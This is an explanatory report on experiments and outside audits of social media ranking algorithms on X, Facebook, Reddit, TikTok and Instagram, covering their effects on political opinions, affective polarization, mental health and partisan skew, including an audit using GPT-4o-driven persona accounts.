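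The other method uses a browser extension, a small program that a user adds to a browser, like an ad blocker. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used one on Facebook, X and Reddit. When a participant opened a feed, the extension requested roughly the first 50 posts from the platform and sent their text to the researchers' server. Software there scored the posts, then reordered them, removed some or added others, and sent the new list back to the browser. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where the platform had put them.

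Sending posts through the server takes time, and people who have to wait may use a site less. The server therefore took half a second for everyone, including the control group, whose posts it returned in their original order. Before any reordering began, the extension gradually lengthened the delay over two weeks, so that new participants would not notice a sudden slowdown and uninstall it.

An easier approach is to show people an imitation of a feed. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), for instance, used saved screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts to study how a post's rank affects the attention it gets. But *Outer Limits* (2026), which describes a way to alter content inside Reddit's real interface, points out that a result from a reconstructed site may not carry over to the real one. Screenshots are also poorly suited to studying changes in opinion, which happen slowly, because people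 can't spend months using them.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users to stick to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 of them completed the surveys before and after the experiment. Previously, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had used the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random regardless of which one people had used before, so they could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

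The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same tab and stayed there. Figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Moved onto the algorithm (580 people, compared with 626) | Moved off it (1,841 people, compared with 1,918) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points |
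| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 points |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points |
| Combined index of political opinions, higher meaning more conservative | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 SD |
| Index of partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD | +0.002 SD |

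None of the changes among people who left the algorithm is statistically significant. The combined index is the best single result because using it avoids picking out whichever of many questions happened to change. Its confidence interval for this group is about −0.03 to 0.06 SD. If leaving had undone the effect of joining, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD, far outside that range, so the lack of an effect is not just a result of too few participants.

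The researchers also found no change in partisanship or in hostility between parties, and could rule out changes larger than about 0.04 standard deviations on an index of the two. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues, where opinions are less settled, but did not become more attached to a party.

Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological and ranked feeds to find out why the effect worked in only one direction. Several hundred participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organizations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. Political activists' share was higher in the ranked feed, at 27% compared with 21%, as was the share of conservative posts, at 17% compared with 15%. The share of liberal posts was about one percentage point higher in the ranked feed.

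People who moved onto the algorithm were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than people who stayed on the chronological feed, and the increase was clearest for conservative activists. This matters because someone who follows a commentator after seeing him in the For You tab will still get his posts in the Following tab.

The researchers checked this by examining participants' Following tabs at the end of the experiment. People who had switched to the algorithm for the summer had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in that tab than people who had never switched, though the interval is wide, from about 17% to 103%. There was no such difference before the experiment. People who left the algorithm showed no matching change, which suggests that they kept following the accounts they had found through it.

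This mechanism could also explain why Meta's 2020 experiment with a chronological feed found no change in attitudes, since nearly all of its participants would have spent years with the ranked feed. But the evidence for this mechanism is less direct than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. The experiment also can't establish that following those accounts caused the change in opinions, because people whose views were already changing might have followed them for that reason.

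The main weakness is that the group that moved onto the algorithm was small. With about 600 people on each side, the study could reliably detect an effect of around 0.12 SD but would often have missed an effect of 0.06 SD. When a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate tends to be too high, because a lower estimate would not have been significant. The true effect may well be nearer the bottom of the interval (0.04 SD) than the top.

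People who had chosen the chronological feed also differed from other users. They were slightly older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control over what one reads. Random assignment makes the comparison within each column of the table fair, but users had chosen their own column, so the difference between columns may partly reflect differences between the users in them.

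Compliance is a smaller problem. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned tab always or most of the time. Among those who ran the recording extension, 89% were on the right tab when they ran it. Imperfect compliance probably made the effect look smaller than it was. If the other 15% in each group had used the wrong tab all summer, 85% of one group and 15% of the other would have used the algorithm, a difference of 70 percentage points. The measured effect of 0.12 SD would then imply that using the algorithm had an effect of about 0.17 SD (0.12 ÷ 0.70).

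The result covers only one platform at one time, and the researchers note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. The method is also difficult to use before a launch, because measuring what happens when people start using an algorithm requires people who have not used it. Twitter's holdout group, which had stayed on the chronological feed since 2016, would have been ideal. A company without such a group can test a new version only on people the old one may already have influenced.

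### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, so comparing it with a chronological feed can't show which kind of post affects people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranked feed and moved only hostile political posts. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

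In July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, the researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans whose For You feeds were at least 5% posts about politics or social issues. A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

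In all, 1,256 people completed the study, which lasted ten days. For the first three days everyone had an ordinary feed. For the next seven, the extension changed the feeds of about half the participants in two parallel experiments:

- In the first, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. People in the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did.
- In the second, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. It took them from other participants' feeds, because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts. People in the treated group saw 23% more hostile posts than the control group did.

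People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how they responded.

Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts and adding less than a quarter had effects of almost the same size, which is odd. People may react more strongly to extra hostility from their own side than to its absence. Or the true effects may differ considerably, since both intervals are wide. The study is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, but a company could not use it to calculate how much a given reduction would change those feelings.

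Participants in such experiments may guess the purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. In this case, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and most of the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that they had been careful not to remove any posts, because doing so could raise concerns about censorship. Participants who scrolled far enough could still reach the posts the researchers had moved down.

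The experiment was too short to show whether the change lasts, since the final survey came a day after it ended. The results for emotions are a reason for caution. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on scales of 0 to 100, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in either emotion in the final survey.

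They also found no significant change in time spent on X or in how often people posted, reposted or liked. With a few hundred people in each group, they could have missed a moderate change, so the result is compatible with the fall in time spent that Ex and colleagues report from research on reranking.

### Five new algorithms on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes would work for months and on other platforms. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between people, chose three entries with the help of a panel of judges, and added two algorithms of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used Facebook, X and Reddit with one of the five algorithms or, in the control group, with the platforms' ordinary ranking.

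The table gives the estimated effect of each algorithm on affective polarization, on an index of good and bad experiences on the platforms, and on time spent on X. Results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Positive experiences (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
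| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with others, mainly ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | **−0.51** |
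| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.19 |

All five estimates showed a reduction in polarization. Taken together, the algorithms reduced it by 0.027 SD, with an interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues compare with two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. The interval for that change just includes zero, so the stronger result is the 0.027 SD reduction in the full index, which also covers how comfortable people are having friends from each party.

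About half of the reduction seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which does not make them less hostile to the other one. The rest seems to have come from people feeling warmer towards the other party. Neither part is significant by itself.

If the algorithms had no effect on polarization, a pooled result at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 2% of the time. A strict correction for the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered would lower the threshold to 0.5%. The fall in positive experiences, 0.038 standard deviations across the five algorithms, would meet that threshold, so the evidence that the new feeds were slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

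Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the fall in positive experiences. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and challenges to people's opinions can be unpleasant. Add News also had one of the two largest effects on polarization. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had a similarly large effect without significantly reducing positive experiences.

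The paper reports that participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The average participant spent about three minutes a day on X in a desktop browser, so the increase there is roughly a tenth. That increase contradicts the common assumption that a less divisive feed must reduce the time users spend on a platform.

The paper presents these time figures as averages for all five algorithms, but its supplement gives nearly the same figures for the two Uprank algorithms alone. A simple average of the table's five estimates for X is about +0.13 minutes, less than half the reported figure, because Diverse Approval reduced time on X. The finding that time on X can rise still holds for some algorithms, including Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic.

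Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much violence the other side supports. No algorithm improved people's scores on a quiz about recent headlines, not even Add News. But general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. The plan had allowed for as many as 12,000. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so the comparison is probably sound, but those who stayed may not resemble those who left.

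The algorithms did not run in the same form throughout. Three started on X and Reddit in early October but on Facebook only on 21 October, about a week before the survey that preceded the election. The team behind Diverse Approval adjusted its rules several times, and a fault in January caused Challenging Stereotypes to supply old posts for about two weeks. These problems make it harder to know which version produced a result, though a platform would face similar ones with a new system.

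It is also unclear whether the algorithms reduced polarization on all three platforms. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the estimated reduction fell to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. It returned to 0.027 SD when they included people who had used X for up to five minutes a week. Such light use could hardly explain the whole effect, so the difference may be due to chance.

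### Hiding toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter change. For six weeks, their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that at least a third of human readers would probably call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make people leave a discussion. Their main analysis covers 664 people, some of whom took part during the 2024 election campaign and others in 2025.

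Hiding toxic posts made people's mental health worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, but fewer people answered that question because the researchers added it partway through. To check whether hiding any posts would cause the same harm, the researchers had the extension hide random posts for part of the control group, and this had no effect on mental health.

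The researchers think the toxic posts had been part of people's social lives. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side came from the user's own side, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from moving toxic posts down without hiding them. The two studies used different questions, so their results are not directly comparable, but lowering a post's rank may be safer than hiding it.

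This experiment doesn't show whether hiding toxic posts reduced hostility between parties, because the researchers saved their political questions for a separate study. But it gives a company that wants to calm political argument a reason to measure more than politics before launching a filter.

### Why the results differ

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
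|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | X's ranked feed replaced the chronological one, or the reverse | Hostile political posts moved up or down in X's ranked feed | Five new algorithms re-ranked, replaced or added posts on Facebook, X and Reddit |
| Participants | 4,965 American X users | 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans with political posts in their feeds | 9,386 Americans who used at least one of the platforms on a desktop computer |
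| Length | Seven weeks in 2023 | Seven days in summer 2024 | Six months around the 2024 election |
| Political opinions | 0.12 SD more conservative after joining the algorithm, no clear change after leaving it | Not a main outcome | Not a main outcome |
| Hostility between parties | No clear change | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder | Polarization index down by 0.027 SD |

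Much of the difference probably comes from what each team changed. Users who moved onto X's algorithm saw more posts from activists, more entertainment and less news. That could shift opinions on current issues without making people dislike the other party more. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to provoke dislike of the other party, and they measured that dislike.

The amount of exposure also differed. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X every day and only in a browser, where the extension could change the feed. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, and the extension could not change the feeds on their phones. A week of nearly complete treatment could easily have a larger effect than months of partial treatment.

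Stray and colleagues present the 1.5-degree effect in their longer experiment as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. However, Stray and colleagues measured the change in the gap between ratings of the two parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured the change in ratings of the other party alone. On the latter measure, the longer experiment's effect would probably be well below 1.5 degrees.

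The findings on hostility conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues' data are consistent with a change of up to about 0.04 SD on their index, and Stray and colleagues report a smaller effect. In a simple comparison of two groups, a tester would need about 21,500 people in each to reliably detect an effect of 0.027 SD. Stray and colleagues could use fewer people because they also compared each person's answers with their answers before the experiment.

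### Limits the experiments share

None of these teams matched participants to voting records, so they can't say whether a feed changed anyone's turnout or vote. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in a year without a national election. The 0.12 SD change they measured was in opinions and can't be converted into votes.

All the participants were Americans who had agreed to take part for money. For the extension studies, they also had to use social media on a desktop computer and let researchers see their feeds. Only 3.7% of the people who took the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge ended up in the study. Most people now use social media mainly on their phones, where the extensions did not work. Switching between tabs on X does work on phones, although Gauthier and colleagues could record feed contents only on desktop computers.

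Clementson's objection that experiments on readers miss changes in what people post applies here too. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarization more if a platform used them for everyone, because people who became less hostile would share less hostile posts and users would have a reason to write constructively. That is plausible, but users might also learn to imitate whatever the software classifies as compassion or reasoning while remaining just as partisan.

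### Testing an algorithm that no platform has launched

Researchers who pay people to switch tabs can only measure algorithms that already exist. With an extension, the researchers' own server ranks the posts, so they can test any rule they can write as software. No platform had built the five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, yet thousands of people used them in their real feeds during a presidential election. Researchers can therefore use an extension to gather evidence about a proposed change before a company releases it.

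The method tests how posts are scored better than how they are gathered. The extension receives only the few dozen posts that the platform has already chosen from hundreds of millions. Stray and colleagues partly overcame this limit by collecting new posts from fixed lists of sources, including 413 accounts on X for Challenging Stereotypes. But they could not search the whole platform, as its own system does, and they lacked most of the private history that a company uses to predict what each user will do.

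A company could remove some of these obstacles by letting outside researchers connect an extension to its unreleased model. The researchers would recruit the participants, choose the survey questions and publish the results, while the company supplied the scores. They would still need time and money. Recruitment for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost more than $400,000, and over 250,000 people started the screening survey. For a few weeks the team used nearly all the capacity of the American market research firms that could find participants, and concluded that a larger budget would not have sped up recruitment much.

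## Outside audits of what feeds show

A browser extension that can rearrange a feed can also record it. Researchers use these recordings, and accounts they create themselves, to audit ranking algorithms. An audit is a systematic measurement of what an algorithm shows users, done by people outside the team that built it. It can establish that one party's posts take up more of a feed than another's, but not that anyone believed those posts or voted differently because of them. Audits normally come after a launch, because outsiders can record only a feed that is already running.

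| Design | What the researchers do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired feeds | Record one person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment | How ranking changes the feed of a real user who has already chosen whom to follow | Needs a platform that offers both feeds |
| Donated feeds | Ask volunteers to let an extension record what they see and click | What real people see in ordinary use | Volunteers differ from other users, and there are few of each kind |
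| Sock puppets | Create accounts and control whom they follow | How the feed responds to a planned difference between accounts | The accounts do not behave like people |
| AI agents | Let a language model decide what each account likes and follows | How the feed responds to accounts that react to what they see | The model may not react as people do |

Small samples are a particular problem for audits that use donated feeds. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) included 51 far-left volunteers. Ranking increased their exposure to the far-left accounts they followed by 21.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0% to 42.6%. It reduced their exposure to right-leaning accounts by an estimated 11.2%, but that interval runs from a 32.8% decrease to a 12.4% increase, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

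### Anger and satisfaction on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, reports a study in which 806 American Twitter users judged the first ten posts from each of their two feeds in February 2023. Some people took part more than once, so the study included 1,730 pairs of feeds and up to 34,600 posts. The browser extension that collected the posts covered the page while it ran, so nobody saw the ranked posts before the survey.

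Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Participants also said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. They answered straight after reading each post, so the figure describes a momentary reaction. It is compatible with Meta's 2020 experiment, in which three months of a chronological feed did not measurably change polarization.

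Participants valued the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the ranked political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. A company that surveyed only satisfaction with the whole feed would have found a small improvement and missed the decline for political posts.

The algorithm showed people political posts from both sides. Posts from the other side made up 16% of political posts in the ranked feed, compared with 11% in the chronological one. The share from the user's own side was nearly the same, at 50% in the ranked feed and 48% in the chronological one.

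Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the collected posts by whether each participant wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally valued posts by favoring the less hostile one, they could reduce hostility without reducing posts from the other side. They had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, though, and a platform has far more.

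### Feeds and users' stated values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded the For You and Following feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then calculated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed.

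The table gives average rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, between participants' own values and the values in different sets of posts.

| Values expressed in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

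People of both parties followed accounts that broadly shared their values. The algorithm favoured posts that fitted those values less well, especially for Democrats. In a second, preregistered study, the correlation for amplified posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The gap between the parties appeared again, but the negative result for Republicans did not.

X tended to amplify posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and to demote those expressing care for other people and nature. The paper appears to compare every participant with the same list of amplified values. If so, the gap between the parties means that X's overall selection was closer to what Republicans care about. This could happen even if the algorithm treated individual Democrats and Republicans the same way.

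Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies help explain the gap. Democrats may reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm, which gives predicted replies a large weight, may then show them more such posts. The participants' own behaviour provides little evidence for this. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the extension captured from 149 people, only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

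Likes and reposts made up more than nine-tenths of the actions recorded in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, and both tended to go to posts that matched people's values. These figures don't support the paper's claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

X did not answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to attract replies. He said this was no longer true because X had given the prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August code adds 15 to the reply weight for such posts rather than multiplying it by 15. Bier's statement is an insider's admission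 that replies had been bringing angry posts into feeds, and is better evidence of that than 65 replies, but it does not address the difference between the parties.

### Sock puppets in two American elections

For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Kayla Duskin and colleagues created 20 Twitter accounts before the 2022 midterms. Each began by following one Senate candidate in a close race. Software then followed up to a dozen more accounts a day, chosen either from Twitter's suggestions or from people retweeted by accounts already followed. Twitter's restrictions left gaps in the data for two accounts. Of the other 18, five ended up with left-leaning networks, five with right-leaning ones and eight with a mixture. The accounts never liked or posted anything. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, the software saved the first 50 posts in each feed,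 90,544 in all.

On a scale from −1 for left-leaning authors to 1 for right-leaning ones, ranking moved the average author shown 0.12 to the right. Whom an account followed mattered far more. Feeds of accounts with left-leaning and right-leaning networks differed by 1.54, about 13 times as much. A company, however, controls only the algorithm and, through its suggestions, part of the network.

Accounts with right-leaning networks saw at least one post about a false or unsupported election rumour in 68 of 240 ranked sessions, compared with 34 of 240 chronological ones. The researchers found no significant difference for the other accounts. They counted every post about a rumour, so some of these posts may have been corrections.

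The results for links to unreliable websites depend on how one counts them.

| Network | Share of all posts, chronological → ranked | Share of posts with links, chronological → ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.7% → 0.1% | 3.8% → 9.0% |
| Mixed | 2.5% → 1.3% | 11.0% → 20.0% |
| Right-leaning | 5.8% → 0.7% | 31.5% → 29.3% |

The ranked feed contained far fewer links overall, so every group saw fewer unreliable ones. For two of the groups, however, unreliable sites made up a larger share of the links that remained. The number of unreliable links is the better guide to how much bad information reaches a voter. Their share is closer to a measure of whether the algorithm promotes unreliable sources over reliable ones, but for the left-leaning networks it is based on just 14 unreliable links out of 157.

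Two years later, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts on X during the presidential campaign. They wanted to study posts from accounts a user does not follow. A chronological feed never shows these posts and so cannot serve as a baseline, so they compared four groups of 30 accounts instead. One group followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, one followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, one followed a balanced selection and one followed nobody. The accounts collected 9.79 million posts between 2 October and 19 November 2024.

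The accounts that followed nobody got feeds that leaned right. Among the 20 authors X showed them most, right-leaning ones had 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. The balanced accounts saw a roughly even mixture, while the partisan accounts saw more of their own side. The authors X amplified received an average of 37% more exposure in left-leaning feeds than in balanced ones, and 30% more in right-leaning feeds.

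The rightward tilt therefore applied to new users who had given X almost no information, and following accounts on both sides removed most of the tilt. Similarly, in a Wall Street Journal test that Democracy Reporting International describes, new accounts interested in subjects such as cooking and crafts soon received posts promoting Donald Trump.

The nearly ten million posts come from four kinds of artificial account. Collecting more posts makes the estimates for those accounts more precise, but it doesn't make the accounts more like voters. Ye and colleagues also gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed, using a formula based on how views are distributed among videos on TikTok and YouTube, and nobody knows how well that formula describes people reading X.

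### Germany and Romania in 2025

Shortly before Germany's election in February 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok, X and Instagram with new accounts on factory-reset devices. Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) explains that the test accounts followed four parties (the CDU, SPD, Greens and AfD) and their leaders. The testers opened the five latest posts from each of these eight political accounts, then recorded what the For You feed recommended.

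Right-leaning posts made up 74% of the political posts on TikTok, 72% on X and 59% on Instagram. Of the partisan posts the platforms recommended from other accounts, 78% on TikTok and 64% on X supported the AfD. Equal treatment would have given each party 25%, and the AfD was polling at about 20%.

The Instagram result is weak evidence of bias. The eight followed accounts supplied 96% of what Instagram showed, so the balance depended mostly on how much each party posted. On TikTok, those accounts supplied only 8%, and the algorithm chose the rest.

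TikTok replied that the method was flawed because it relied on only a few test accounts (Mezha, 2025). That is a fair objection to any claim about typical German users, and Nieman Lab does not give the total number of accounts or posts, which would be needed to calculate a margin of error. Global Witness's Ellen Judson acknowledged that the group did not know why the platforms had recommended these posts.

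Global Witness published another test of TikTok in May. Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025) noted that nobody had repeated the trials. Global Witness answered that TikTok had repeatedly failed to explain how it ranks posts during elections, and that its method was the best available until the company became more open. TikTok could settle much of this dispute with its own records, and EU law may oblige it to share some of them with approved researchers.

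Part of the AfD's share may reflect how much its supporters post, since a party with many fan pages will appear more often even if the algorithm treats every post alike. In a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also included in Democracy Reporting International's review, TikTok showed 9 of 13 accounts material about the AfD before material about any other party. Nearly all of the AfD material came from fan pages, whereas the first posts about other parties usually came from official accounts.

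AlgorithmWatch and the Digital Forensic Research Lab studied public engagement counts on X, and their result was more limited than what Global Witness found in its feeds. They found that the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, gained a great deal of engagement after her exchanges with Musk, but they found no general rise for the party. Both findings can be correct, because likes and reposts do not record what the feed showed.

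In Romania, the digital rights group ApTI audited Facebook, Instagram and TikTok during the 2025 presidential election. It collected thousands of posts using four new accounts, according to EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026). Three posed as adults and followed only the candidates. The fourth posed as a minor and followed educational and gaming accounts. None of the four liked or shared anything.

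The adult accounts saw about as much political content from personal accounts they didn't follow as from the candidates they followed. ApTI believes this disregards users' explicit choices, but people who follow a candidate may also want to see political content from others.

More seriously, it found that the amount of political content did not fall during the legally required period of electoral silence, when campaigning was illegal, and some accounts saw a larger proportion of it than before. On TikTok, 80% of the posts in the minor's feed had a political message. An account that follows only presidential candidates gives an algorithm little other information to use, which could explain the adults' feeds but not the minor's.

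EDRi reports that the platforms did not reply. ApTI concedes that keeping political recommendations out of feeds during the electoral silence would be complicated, though not impossible. A company knows the dates in advance, so it could test for this before the campaign begins. X's filter for Brazil's elections shows that a platform can write election rules into its code.

### Why audits disagree

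Global Witness's accounts on X followed all four German parties and received a feed that was 72% right-leaning. Three months earlier, Ye and colleagues' balanced accounts in the United States had received an even mixture. In Twitter's own 2020 study, far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate ones did. The studies differ in country, date and version of the algorithm, and any of these could explain the contrast. The choice of method can also change the result, even when the algorithm stays the same.

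Bouchaud and Ramaciotti demonstrated this on a simulated platform in *Auditing the audits* (2024). They trained a model on donated Twitter feeds to predict whether a user would like or repost a given post. They then used real posts from March 2023 to build feeds for 6,363 French accounts over 15 days, ranking the posts once by predicted engagement and once by time. Because they had written the ranking rule, they could hold it constant and vary only the audit.

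Across all users, posts by far-right members of parliament appeared 70% more often in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, a larger gain than left-wing members had. But when the researchers divided users by their politics, the algorithm mostly favoured politicians a user already agreed with. Far-left users saw 42% more posts from Communist members and 31% fewer from President Macron's party. An auditor who looked only at the overall figures would miss this pattern and report that the algorithm favours the right.

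An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a chronological feed shows each of 600 right-leaning and 400 left-leaning users ten posts from their own side and five from the other. A ranked feed instead shows each user fifteen and four, respectively. Views of right-wing posts rise from 8,000 to 10,600, or 32.5%, and views of left-wing posts rise from 7,000 to 8,400, or 20%. The algorithm applies the same rule to both sides, and the right gains more because it has more users.

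Whether an audit counts people or views can reverse its result. In the simulation, 9.7% fewer far-left users saw at least one post from the far-left party LFI in the ranked feed, but far-left users' total views of LFI's posts rose by 34.4%. Counting people reached, as Twitter's researchers did, would show a loss, while counting views would show a gain.

The number of accounts a sock puppet follows also affects an audit's results. For simulated users who followed 10 to 100 accounts, the median post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. For those who followed a realistic number of accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, a much wider gap. Audits that follow few accounts can therefore understate the effect of ranking. The opposite conclusion appears in one passage of the paper, but these figures and its final discussion support this one.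 Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, while Global Witness's test accounts followed eight and Ye and colleagues' partisan ones followed 14.

Milli and colleagues compared the first ten posts in each feed, which may somewhat overstate the difference that users experience, because volunteers typically read about 30 posts at a sitting. In the first ten posts, the variety of authors was 40% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, compared with 30% lower over sessions of realistic length.

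Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulated platform does not reproduce Twitter's algorithm, since it ignores replies and recommends only posts from accounts a user follows. The simulation shows that auditors who study the whole population can mistake personalization for a partisan tilt, but not that Twitter's researchers did so. To find out, an auditor would need to know each user's politics independently of what the algorithm has already shown them, which is difficult with real people.

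### Accounts run by AI agents

Morosini, Cen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inventing the users in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). They used American survey data to write 14 personas, each with an age, sex, place of residence, education and political outlook, and created 80 X accounts for each persona, 1,120 in total. The language model GPT-4o read every post in character and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. From 5 to 28 November 2024, each account was scheduled to have four sessions a day in the For You feed and four in the chronological feed. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.

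The table shows how much more or less common each type of post was in the For You feed than in the chronological feed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of post | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +18% (13 to 25) | +9% (2 to 18) |
| Right-leaning | +22% (12 to 34) | +25% (16 to 37) |
| Left-leaning | −1% (−11 to 9) | −17% (−29 to −6) |
| Toxic | +80% (50 to 110) | −4% (−17 to 12) |
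| Setting groups against each other | +37% (27 to 47) | +26% (15 to 43) |

X showed left-leaning personas no more left-leaning posts, and right-leaning posts gained about equally among left-leaning and right-leaning personas. On this evidence, personalization towards each user's own side does not explain the whole tilt.

Ranking may not explain all of it either. The For You feed also draws on accounts a user does not follow, and the test began on the day Trump won the election. If conservatives posted more in the following weeks, even a neutral selection from the whole platform would have contained more of their posts.

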